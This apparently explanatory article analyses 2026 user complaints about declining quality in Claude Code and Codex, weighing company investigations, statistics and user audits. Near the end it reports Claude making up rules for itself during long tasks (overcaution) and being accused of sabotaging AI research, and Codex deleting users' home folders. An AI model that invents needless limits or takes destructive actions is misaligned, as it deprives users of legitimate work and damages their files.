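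A 3% drop is easy to miss. If a model normally passes 70% of tasks, reliably detecting a fall to 67% takes about 3,800 independent attempts with each prompt, although comparing results on the same tasks can reduce that number. A company that runs many evaluations will also see some scores fall by chance, and could mistake these for real declines. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models had similar drops. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or say whether 3% means percentage points.

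The company says the limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so removing one of those changes instead might also have restored the score. Ablation can also miss a harmful line. If either of two lines is enough to cause the harm on its own, engineers would see no improvement until they removed both.

In any case, the length limits were in use for four days in April, so they can't have caused complaints in March.

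### Single reports and overall averages

In all three investigations, the companies' usual metrics and evaluations missed faults that specific reports helped to expose. The faults were small when averaged over all users, but some users had a severe problem that they could describe precisely. Anthropic says the users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples ultimately made the 2026 fixes possible. Fitch's report also worked because OpenAI's engineers could check his claim without trusting him.

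Users can also trace changes through their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both changes fit well with the effort setting and the reasoning bug, although InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify all her claims. Because the audit compares different periods, a change in the tasks could also explain part of the shift.

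Most of the faults were outside the model. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints of spring 2026 were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. An exception was Codex's tendency to delete and recreate files, which OpenAI planned to address mainly by improving future models.

Finding a fault during a wave of complaints doesn't prove that the fault caused the wave. Any product this large contains bugs, and a good team that spends a week looking will find some, even if the complaints come from rising expectations. The causal claim is stronger if the affected users complained while the fault was active and stopped after the fix. The output corruption comes closest to meeting this test because its symptom was so specific. The companies have shown that the other faults existed and could plausibly annoy people, but without complaint counts nobody can calculate what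 share of the complaints each fault caused.

Companies also have less reason to write about a wave of complaints when they investigate it and find no fault. We can therefore learn little about how often complaints are justified from three published investigations that all found faults.

### What users dispute

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and many users don't trust it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that some felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong. One user doubted that the company had fixed everything, because they had found Claude Code barely usable in the previous few days. This could mean that a fault remained, or that the user was now watching for mistakes.

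Others suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes, and both can be true. One Hacker News commenter argued that Anthropic cleared the reasoning from idle sessions to cut costs, and that shorter waits were a convenient excuse. Anthropic's account does mention cost, but as a saving for the user. The bug would have done the same damage whatever the motive, so tracing it can't show why Anthropic cleared the reasoning.

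Some of the evidence against Anthropic is weak too. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but Nolan's article doesn't describe the tasks or the calculation. It also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models shows very little about a month of faults in the surrounding software.

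InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the length limits. The user wrote a script to counteract those instructions and got better results, which InfoQ treats as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five problems at once, and the article mentions no comparison on the same tasks.

### Later complaints in 2026

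In July 2026, some Codex users lost the contents of their home folders. 24tv.ua's *Будьте обрежені* reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was trying to create a temporary folder and deleted the home folder by mistake. The error was the model's, but it happened only when users had given Codex full access to the computer and switched off automatic checks, so tighter permissions would also have prevented the damage.

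In November, several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, particularly research on AI. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company had not trained it to do so. According to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026), he attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them when they no longer help. Anthropic had seen this in two models and in its internal work. Until it has a fix, the company recommends asking Claude to review those rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

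The suspicion had some basis. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it limited some answers about language-model research without telling users. It withdrew the hidden limits two days later, on 10 June, and Arbus admitted that hiding them had been a mistake. A user who complained during those two days that something was interfering with their work could have been right, but a search for bugs would not have found the cause.

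Some of the November accusations relied on Claude's own explanations of its behaviour. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* cites startup founder Drew Breunig's objection that a model will almost always apologise after a failed session, even if its decision was correct. An apology is therefore poor evidence of what went wrong. Rerunning the same task with one thing changed would be a much better test.

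OpenAI has automated part of this work. In November, it described a system in which AI agents investigate slowdowns in ChatGPT and propose fixes for engineers to review. In just over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found a root cause in over 600. But each investigation starts with a performance alert, so the system would probably never have looked into a calculation that had slowed down on a user's own computer.
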